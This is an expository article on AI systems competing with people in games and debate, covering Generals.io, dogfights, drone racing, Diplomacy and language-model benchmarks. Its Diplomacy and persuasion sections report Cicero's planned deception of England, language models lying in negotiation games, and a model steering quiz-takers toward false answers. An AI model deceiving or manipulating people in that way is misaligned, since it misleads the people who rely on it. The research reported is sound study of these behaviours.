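DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it published later that year, which used an in-game camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. This version reached Grandmaster, the top league on the public ladder, and ranked above 99.8% of players there. The best professionals are in the remaining 0.2%, so this ranking doesn't make it superhuman.

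OpenAI Five was also limited to about seven actions per second, and it took about a fifth of a second to react, roughly as long as a person. Its designers wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. When OpenAI let the public play against it in April 2019, it won more than 99% of over 7,000 games. Strategies that reliably beat it were therefore hard to find, but a team that found one could reuse it because the program didn't learn from its losses.

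### Generals.io

In the browser game Generals.io, each turn lasts half a second and a player can make one move per turn, so everyone has the same speed limit. The two-player version uses a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player has a base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. A general produces one army unit every two turns, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Opposing armies cancel out one for one, so 30 units that attack 22 win with 8 left.

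In Generals.io, players see only their own land and the cells next to it, but a scoreboard shows each side's total army and land. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units. The castle then produces one unit every two turns, so it takes 80 to 100 turns, or less than a minute, to replace them. Until then the player has a smaller army, and an opponent who notices can attack.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned the game without human examples. Its neural network has about 15 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models. The network receives the current view, a memory of what the player has seen, and the opponent's army and land totals over the last 512 turns. The program trained only against its current self, without a league like AlphaStar's. Its only reward was +1 for a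 win and −1 for a loss, whereas OpenAI Five also received many smaller rewards that its designers chose.

A win-or-loss reward is hard to learn from at first, because two players who move at random almost never find each other's bases. Real games place the bases at least 17 steps apart, so the team began with bases two to six steps apart, where even random play sometimes captures one. Whenever the program won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, the team moved the bases further apart. After five stages, the program was playing at full distance. Training took seven days on four Nvidia H200 AI chips and covered about 40 billion turns, which would take more than 600 years at normal speed.

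Straka and colleagues ran the finished program unchanged on the public ladder for two months in spring 2026. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Including a few later games, it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18, which corresponds to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. It was clearly better than the best human players, but those two still won 26% and 36% of their games against it.

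To find out which ingredients mattered, the team trained and compared different versions.

| Change | Effect on playing strength |
|---|---|
| Play with an average of the network's recent settings instead of the latest ones | +65 Elo on average after the early stages, +32 at the end |
| Learn only from the 25–75% of moves whose results were most unexpected | +150 to +250 Elo after 24 hours |
| Add a reward for having more army and land than the opponent | +150 Elo after 24 hours, +90 after 48 hours |
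| Reduce the learning rate and the bonus for varied play on a different schedule | Little difference |

Averaging may help because the program keeps responses to strategies that its latest version no longer meets in self-play. Discarding the less informative moves, many of which come from games that one side has already won, lets the program play more new games per hour but not learn more from each one. The finished program used both methods but not the extra reward, which gives it some human knowledge about what a good position looks like and helped less as training went on. The team did not run a comparison for the gradual increase in distance, although they say training at full distance from the start doesn't work.

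The program still had some advantages in speed and precision. It ran on a laptop and chose a move in about 0.03 seconds, whereas a person has to look, decide and click within half a second. It also counts perfectly and keeps a full record of what it has seen. However, an older hand-written program called Human.exe has most of the same advantages and is much weaker than the top players. It lost all 13 of its games against the new program, and its rating at the time was at most 77, compared with 109 for the best human. So speed and exact arithmetic are not enough to beat the best people at Generals.io, and much of the new program's success must come from better decisions.

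Those decisions appear to include a guess about where the enemy is. After the two sides meet, one part of the network tends to concentrate on one area of the map. Before the enemy base comes into view, that area is within one 3-by-3 block of the base's true position 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess. This ability developed from winning and losing alone, whereas Ataraxos needed a separate network to guess hidden pieces.

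The top human played 256 games against the same fixed program and won 26% of them, which gave that player many more chances to find a weakness than Pim Niemeijer had in 20 games of Stratego. The two best humans won only three of their last 15 games against the program. This is good evidence that it has no weakness a strong player can easily find. It is weaker evidence of what a program trained to attack it would find, as KataGo's record before the ring attack illustrates.

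### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one dogfights. The winner, from the small contractor Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's program, which also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

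The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and orientation of the enemy aircraft 50 times per second, with no sensor errors, and also supplied the enemy's remaining health. A pilot in a real dogfight has to find the other aircraft by eye, judge its movement, and keep it in sight while turning hard. Banger flew with a joystick and a virtual-reality headset, so he had to do much of this too. The defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the program had perfect information and the conditions were unrealistic for air combat.

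The scoring also favoured precision. Neither side fired bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever the enemy was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.5 at 1,750 feet. A program that could hold its nose on a target for a moment at close range therefore gained a great deal. Fortune (2020) named more accurate aim as one of the strengths of Heron's program.

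Some of the program's advantage came from not following Air Force training rules, which require a minimum distance between aircraft and forbid shots from nearly head-on. Aviation Week's *DARPA* quotes Banger as saying that he was reluctant to break the habit of following these rules and that the AI exploited this. The rules exist because collisions kill people, so a pilot might have good reason to keep following them in real combat, but a collision in the simulator only loses the round.

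Banger could adapt during the match, while Heron's programs could not learn. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he had watched Heron's aggressive attacks in earlier rounds and tried to evade them. He survived longer but never fired a shot. In the last round he flew down towards the minimum altitude, below which an aircraft lost automatically. Aviation Week reports that Heron's programs had once broken this limit in almost half of their defensive situations, but its engineers had fixed the problem before the final. The exploit was sensible but no longer worked, and five rounds gave Banger little time to find another.

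It is unclear from the trials how much of the 5–0 result came from tactics. Testing that would require a program that received only what a pilot can see and could aim no better than a pilot. Still, a narrow system with no understanding of war beat a highly trained person in a gunfight with perfect information.

Lockheed's program also needed a lot of expert help. It consisted of three specialist components and a selector that chose between them ten times per second. One component manoeuvred into a safe position behind the enemy, and the other two concentrated on shooting, one more cautiously than the other. Fighter pilots helped to design the rewards, including one for pointing at the enemy from behind. The program needed these rewards because a program that acts at random almost never hits anything. The Generals.io program needed nearby bases for the same reason.

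### The X-62A

The trials were a low-risk preparation for live flights. DARPA's programme then used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. In September 2023 the aircraft flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but DARPA reported that they never had to during these fights. Engineers changed over 100,000 lines of software during the 21 flights leading up to the dogfights.

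DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights are evidence that software developed with machine learning can control a real fighter safely during a dogfight, but not that it can beat a good pilot. People chose the opponent, set the safety limits and decided when each fight began and ended.

### Drone races against champions

Autonomous drones have raced human champions in the physical world, and the results are public. In drone racing, pilots fly small drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In 2019, the best autonomous drone took 11 seconds to complete a course that the professional Gabriel Kocher flew in six (Fortune, 2019). Autonomous drones have since caught up, but how they did so depends heavily on the conditions.

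| Races | What the machine could sense | Human opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, held in 2022 | Onboard cameras and motion sensors | Three champions | Machine won 15 of 25 |
| Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | One onboard camera and motion sensors | Three world champions | Machine won all three |
| Abu Dhabi, January 2026 | One onboard camera and motion sensors | World champion MinChan Kim | Machine lost 5–4 |
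| Zurich, published in 2026 | Exact positions of all drones from external cameras | Five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper | A machine finished first in all nine |

Swift, from the University of Zurich, was the first autonomous drone to beat champions, in results its team published in 2023. It raced on the team's own indoor track. In Abu Dhabi, independent organisers supplied the drones and the track, and banned external tracking and precise measurement of the course. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts these conditions with those of earlier AI victories, which mostly took place on the machines' "home turf" of simulated and structured environments.

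*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone from Delft University of Technology that won the 2025 event. It reached 100 km/h and completed the two-lap course in as little as 16.56 seconds. The humans who finished their races in the knockout tournament took between 19.1 and 24.1 seconds. However, none of the three pilots who raced the Delft drone recorded a finishing time, and the drone didn't record one in the final either. The drone was clearly faster than the pilots, but the results also depended on who crashed and when.

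MinChan Kim exploited this nine months later. His opponent, a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing, had flown the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds according to the organiser, A2RL. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early races, flew cleanly, and waited for it to crash. The score reached 4–4, and in the last race the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. A drone that is always faster but crashes in half its races only ties with a slower pilot who always finishes. Kim's patience worked because he could keep flying after mistakes that ended the drone's race.

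In the Zurich races, pressure had the opposite effect. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schaepper finished all ten solo trials without crashing. In five races against one machine, Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average, while the machine finished every time. With three machines in the race, Schaepper averaged 58% and the machines 92%. Schaepper usually fell behind and then took greater risks to catch up.

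In Zurich, the machine seems to have gained its advantage over the champion, Schaepper, at the start and flown the later laps no faster than he did. Its best solo time for three laps was 16.065 seconds and his was 17.109, a gap of 1.04 seconds. The gap between their best first laps was 1.09 seconds, though these times may come from different trials.

Geles and colleagues say that winning a race between two drones is largely a matter of flying fast laps, because once the faster drone is ahead, the other can hardly affect it. Strategy matters more with four drones. In simulations, programs trained only for speed had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate, because they all took the same route. The Zurich team trained their program against its own earlier versions and 20 other programs, including some that did not react to rivals. Averaged over races with one to eight drones, this cut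 the crash rate from 78% to 23%. Programs trained only for speed still won the most simulated four-drone races, so the safer program is better only if finishing second or third has some value.

Programs can also learn to adjust how much risk they take to the state of the race. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a drone that learned to block its rival when trained with a reward based mainly on competition. Its top speed was 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but 8.7 once the opponent had crashed. Kim took a similar approach, but he devised it for a particular opponent, while the drone learned its habits in training.

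### From simulation to reality

The Generals.io simulator matches the real game almost perfectly. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games through it, the owner and army size of every cell agreed with the game's own software after every turn. Skill learned in the simulator therefore carried over directly to the public ladder.

Small numerical differences can change the result of a simulated dogfight. Lockheed's program sometimes won on one type of graphics chip and lost on another, although the starting position and the network were the same. The chips' outputs differed by about one part in a million, and these differences built up as the program made 50 decisions per second. Pope and colleagues solved the problem by truncating the program's inputs and commands to fewer decimal places.

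A real drone differs far more from its simulated version. Its motors lose power, its camera shifts after a crash, and the airflow around it takes a lot of computation to simulate. The Delft team therefore gave the simulated drone different properties in each training flight, usually varying each one by up to 40% or 50%. Their network had to learn to fly any drone within this range, so it could cope with a real one whose exact properties nobody knew. On the drone's fastest lap, some measured forces differed by over 30% from the simulator's standard values, but the drone stayed under control.

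Simulation predicted the Delft drone's lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it didn't reproduce the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. Hard turns sometimes overloaded the motion sensor and caused crashes, so the engineers programmed the drone to use a calculated acceleration when the sensor's reading looked wrong. The drone also ignored camera measurements that differed too much from its predicted position, and it once completed the course with half its images corrupted.

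External tracking avoids much of this difficulty. In Zurich, the machine received every drone's position and velocity from cameras around the room, while Schaepper saw only video from the front of one drone. This makes the comparison more like AlphaDogfight than the races in Abu Dhabi. *On Your Own* (2025) gives some idea of how much tracking equipment helps. Its drone beat professional pilots in an arena where the team could use the equipment to fine-tune the system, but was only competitive with a champion where they couldn't. The opponents were different, so the equipment may not explain all of the difference in results.

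The Zurich team also had to simulate turbulence from nearby drones, which they approximated with thousands of moving particles. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at TII Racing, told Khaleej Times that turbulence from another drone could affect their drone's sensors enough to make it lose control, and that unfamiliar lighting could confuse its camera. The team had included disturbances in training, but Al Shehhi said some problems become apparent only after a real race.

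People did most of the adapting between races. The Delft engineers trained several networks during the competition, from a cautious one that succeeded in 88% of its flights to the much faster one they used against the human pilots. After a crash or repair, they flew the course with a safer network and used the images to recalculate the camera's angle. Their drone relied on gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot could fly through a gate of another shape without new training. It also couldn't detect other drones, and in a separate race between four machines, it took off first, caught up with the slower drones and flew into one.

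## Diplomacy and debate: winning through language

In the contests so far, a program could win without help from its opponents. That is very hard in Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each control a power, such as France or Turkey, and compete for 34 supply centres. Each centre supports one army or fleet, and a player who holds 18 wins.

Players begin every turn by negotiating privately in pairs. They then write orders for their units in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied area normally fails unless a second unit, which can belong to another player, supports it. Each player starts with only three or four units and so has a strong reason to form alliances. But the rules don't enforce promises, and only one player can win outright.

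Diplomacy is still a bounded contest, because players can say anything but only their orders change the board. If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring system divides the points among the survivors in proportion to the square of each one's centre count. For example, if four survivors hold 14, 10, 6 and 4 centres, the squares add up to 348, so the leader scores 196/348, or 56%. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

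### Why self-play is not enough

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play alone to play Diplomacy without messages. In a two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% over 26 games against top players, after an adjustment for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Like KataGo, DORA still had exploitable weaknesses. Even against the strongest version, an attacker that trained against a fixed copy won 86% of its games.

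In games with all seven powers, DORA did well only when other copies of itself were playing. The researchers tested it in games between one copy of one program and six copies of another. SearchBot, in the table below, is an earlier program built on records of human games.

| Single program | Six copies of | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
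| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play from a human-trained start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play from a human-trained start | DORA | 3.2% |

Conventions explain most of this. When two allies attack a third player, one has to move and the other has to support exactly that move. If both order support, nothing happens. As in the Lemonade Stand Game, each arrangement works only if everyone expects it, and self-play may settle on one that the other players don't use. Even two training runs of DORA ended up with incompatible conventions. Pluribus didn't have this problem in six-player poker, probably because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

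Messages make the problem much worse. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that programs that learned to talk only by talking to one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

The solution, used in a program called Diplodocus, was to keep self-play but penalise the program for straying too far from the way people play. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, had a similar penalty for straying from random play. Diplodocus played without messages in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, against six humans in every game. Its two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

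Diplodocus did more than imitate the human data. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project's successor, told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early. Players often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra borrowed some of its ideas and says they helped him match its results for much of one tournament.

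### How Cicero works

Cicero, which Meta released in 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players. A planner decides what to do, and a language model puts the plan into words (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*).

The planner starts with a network that imitates people. Its training data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included messages, nearly 13 million in all. Given the board and the conversation so far, the network estimates how likely a human player would be to choose each action. Imitation alone is unreliable, because the network can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. Cicero therefore also considers what each player stands to gain. It gives an action a probability proportional to

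τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the imitation network's probability for action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected value to the player who takes it. The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits. Suppose England has promised to leave France alone. The imitation network gives England a 90% chance of keeping the promise and a 10% chance of attacking. Keeping the promise is worth 0.20 of the game to England, and attacking is worth 0.30.

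| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 76% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% |

Cicero draws λ from a range of values and repeats the calculation because each player's best action depends on what the others do. It uses the same calculation to deal with lies, without trying to judge whether a message is sincere. A promise makes the promised action more likely in the imitation network, and the value calculation makes it less likely if the player would gain by breaking the promise.

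Cicero uses a very small λ of 0.003 for its own move. If values are shares of the game, a gain of only 0.7 percentage points is enough for it to choose a move that people make 10% of the time over one they make 90% of the time. So it predicts that other players will behave like people, but its own moves can depart much further from human play.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England replies with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England asks it to vacate two valuable areas as part of the deal, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

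The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. It learned from internet text and then from the messages in the human games. To connect words to plans, the researchers labelled each training message with the actions it implied for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplies those actions. For Cicero, it uses the move Cicero currently intends to make. For the recipient, it picks the plausible move that would help Cicero most. Experts judged messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

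Several filters then remove bad messages. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intended moves. A third estimates how the recipient would react and blocks messages that would make Cicero's plan less valuable, such as one that warns a neighbour of an attack.

### Forty games online

Cicero's results against human players were excellent, but they don't make it superhuman. In 40 online league games between August and October 2022, its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

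The playing conditions helped Cicero. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, so nobody could discuss plans at length. The website mentioned its past involvement in AI research, but nobody told the players that a program was in their games. Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped to hide these mistakes, since hurried people make them too. One player wondered after a game whether an account was a bot, but the suspicion didn't spread.

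Cicero also considered only how a message would affect players' actions that turn. It could not work out that a favour now might earn an ally's trust for the next five years of the game, something good human players think about constantly.

### Tactics or talk?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Writing in full English gave those three no clear advantage over sending random messages from old games. The best form of communication, in which only messages about game actions got through, added about 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero share the same habits, so they have less need to talk than people do.

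The researchers then ran 24 games with people, who knew that programs were playing and had ten minutes per turn. Cicero won 20, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. People may also have been at a disadvantage because they were outnumbered by players with shared habits, as SearchBot was among the DORAs. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, which is better evidence of its tactical strength.

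To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and took Cicero's planned orders from its planner. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient switched to an order the sender had suggested.

| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

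People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when they talked to other people. Distrust of machines may explain part of this gap, because players became fairly good at recognising Cicero by the end of a game. Players in the 2022 league had no reason to suspect a machine, so Cicero might have persuaded more of them. Either way, Cicero didn't need to be especially persuasive to win.

### Was Cicero honest?

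Meta AI presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics, and Bakhtin and colleagues call the system "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Data from Wongkamjan and colleagues' games give this some support. About 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people contained a commitment that it then broke, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% of people's messages. These figures are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real.

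People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to one another. They caught only five of the 45 lies that people told each other.

In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) reject Meta's description of Cicero and argue that it planned its deception in one game. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and reported to Germany once England was reassured.

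Cicero's design suggests how a system built to be honest could do this. Its messages matched the move it intended at the time, but it recalculated its plan after every message and was not required to tell anyone when the plan changed. The planner also controlled only what Cicero said about the current turn. For later turns, the language model received moves predicted by imitating people, so a promise of future help might reflect what a human would typically say rather than Cicero's plan. The value filter also blocked truthful messages that would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero was therefore honest in the narrow sense that it usually described its current plan accurately, but an ally who relied on it could still be badly misled.

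### Language models at the table

Cicero needed a specially built planner because the language models of 2022 couldn't play Diplomacy well. Researchers have since tried relying more on the language model. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for the version of Diplomacy without messages. It averaged 23.0% when it played one power against six copies of another program. The opposing programs included a version of Cicero without its planning search.

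Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had ordinary chat models play the full game with no special training. Software described the board in words and listed the legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, even though the models had a list of legal moves.

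The small models were also far too passive. Mistral-Small told its units to stay in place 59% of the time, which fell to 24% after the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks. With the new instructions, another small model won nine games out of ten, up from three. A person who knew the game had to spot the problem and rewrite the instructions.

Training can also improve these models, though not reliably. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, spent about $30,000 on reinforcement learning for a large open model, Qwen3-235B. They compared two runs of 3,200 game records each, and the model improved in only one. Such a model can already use English, so it doesn't have to develop a language during training, as a model trained from scratch through self-play would. It could still develop negotiating habits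 that suit other programs better than people.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that human players who discussed specific moves and built rapport tended to gain more supply centres. Three fairly small language models used a different mix of tactics from the human players, and training them on successful human conversations brought their mix closer to the human one. The team didn't test whether this training helped the models win.

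Unlike these studies, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) put language models against people, in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to capture. They can negotiate privately, with at most eight messages per conversation, and can break any deal they make. Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three language models. The researchers then ran games from the same starting positions with a model in the human's place.

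| Player | Games won from the same positions |
|---|---|
| People | 41.5% |
| Average of six language models | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |

People clearly beat the average model at this game of alliances and betrayal, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model with no training for the game, did about as well as they did. The people were educated adults but not experts, and none played more than six games.

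Talking mattered much more here than it did among copies of Cicero. A model won 12% of its games when it could not negotiate, compared with 22% when it could. The designers had deliberately kept the planning simple, so tactics had less effect on who won. The models' main weakness was that they were too generous. They promised to send troops to an opponent in 38% of their deals, assuming no deal contained more than one such promise, while people did so in about 6%. The models' win rate rose to 33% when the researchers told them to deceive opponents where necessary. Instructions to bargain harder or to ask for more support worked almost as well.

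Models also deceived without that instruction. Judging by their written reasoning, they sent a deceptive message in 20% of negotiations on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%. Yet Gemini kept 78% of its agreements, compared with 65% for people. It may have lied mostly about its secret aims and not about what it would do next. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares language models using Werewolf, which tests deception more directly because some players have to hide which side they are on.

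### Debating against human persuaders

Diplomacy players know that anyone trying to persuade them is a rival, and persuasion is easier to study when the listener has less reason to resist. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

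With that information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving a participant toward its side. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.81/2.81, so GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without the information, it had no clear advantage over people.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people in which participants took a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer, either right or wrong. The human persuaders were paid for success. Participants chose the persuader's answer about 68% of the time when the persuader was the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 60% when it was a person. The model was better at steering people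 towards both true and false answers. Its opponents were ordinary participants, so the study doesn't show that it could beat a trial lawyer or an experienced salesperson.

The largest experiment suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends more on its training and instructions than on personal data. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personalisation made much less difference. The most successful methods worked largely by getting the model to include more factual claims in the conversation, but they also made those claims less accurate. The experiment had no human persuaders,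 but a person would find it hard to produce relevant facts and figures that quickly on hundreds of topics.

All three experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more persuasive. The experiments also measured what people said shortly after a conversation, and changing someone's answer to a survey or quiz is easier than getting a wary rival in Diplomacy to move an army.

### What a program has to know about people

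In Diplomacy, programs need more knowledge as the game involves more cooperation. In the two-player version, France against Austria, a program given only the rules learned through self-play to beat the best human players. With seven players and no messages, a program also needed records of how people play. When players could talk, it also needed records of players' conversations and a language model trained on text from the internet.

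None of this required general intelligence. Cicero modeled in detail how people talk and act in one game on one website, and it could do nothing else. Its tactics made up for what it lacked in persuasion. It also couldn't be expected to work against players with hours to negotiate or with different habits, because they could behave in ways its human data didn't cover. A new negotiation game would require new human data, which might not exist.

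Open debate is different because the subject can be anything. A specialist system trained on arguments about taxes could contribute little to a debate about nuclear power, and an opponent could change the subject. All the systems that compete with people in open debate are general-purpose models.

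## General-purpose language models as players

Being able to debate any subject doesn't by itself make a general-purpose model good at chess or poker. If broad ability brings strategic skill, a model's general progress would show roughly how dangerous an opponent it would be in an untested contest. Otherwise, every contest needs its own test. Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether broad ability brings this skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had leading models play chess, poker and Werewolf, and found that a model could lead at one game and lose at another. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues used newly invented games in *GENSTRAT*, and much the same models did well in nearly all of them.

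### Three famous games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' platform, Game Arena, is a project of Google and its data-science site Kaggle. Software describes the game in text, and the model replies with an action. The models get no extra training and no tools such as a chess engine. Game Arena tested the leading models of February 2026, eleven at chess, ten at poker and eight at Werewolf.

In chess, the model receives the current position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If it makes an illegal move, it is told only that the move was illegal, and it loses the game after four failures on the same turn. Each pair of models played 40 games.

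The poker was two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus played. Each of the 45 pairs of models played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping cards the second time. Within a sequence, each model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards, so it had a good chance to spot the opponent's habits. Its instructions were to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

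Werewolf has eight players, two of whom are secretly Werewolves. The others are four Villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. The Werewolves choose a victim every night, and every day the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the surviving players. Under the usual rules the village won 73% of test games, because the Seer could reveal its role at once and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. The designers banned protecting the same player twice in a row and made a few other changes, which cut the village's win rate to 57%.

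The table gives chess ratings relative to the weakest model, poker winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (the unit used earlier for Libratus), and rankings in Werewolf.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Werewolf place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +466 | 3 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +297 | – |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +271 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +176 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +128 | 5 |
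| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +55 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −101 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −152 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −192 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −949 | 8 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker, while the two Claude models played chess poorly but made a profit at poker. A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, with 0 meaning no relation. In these results, the correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.16 between chess and poker. These figures are rough because they cover so few models.

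Gemini 3 Pro played poker too cautiously. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5 mini played too aggressively, raising with 98% of its hands when it acted first. It lost more than it would have by folding every hand, which loses at most 750 units per hand on average. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, probably because constant raising works well against a player who folds too often.

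The poker ranking depends on who else is playing. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it finished third because it won so much from the weak ones. GPT-5.2's margin was three times Libratus's margin against professionals, but GPT-5.2 was playing other language models, which were still losing to a specialist program.

Google built the platform, and its models led two of the three games. However, the team has published the code and full game records, and Gemini models also top an independent chess leaderboard.

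### How good the newest models are at chess

A rating of 1,325 points above the weakest model can't be compared with human ratings until the models have played engines of known strength. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent leaderboard, tests models against several such engines and includes models released up to November 2026. It uses the rating scale of the chess site Lichess, where ratings are higher than those of the international federation, FIDE.

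| Model and reasoning effort | Released | Lichess rating | 95% interval | Estimated FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 2,132 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 1,763 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | November 2025 | 1,963 | 1,813–2,112 | 1,735 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 1,652 |
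| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 1,545–1,741 | – |
| GPT-5.2, high | December 2025 | 1,072 | 882–1,261 | – |

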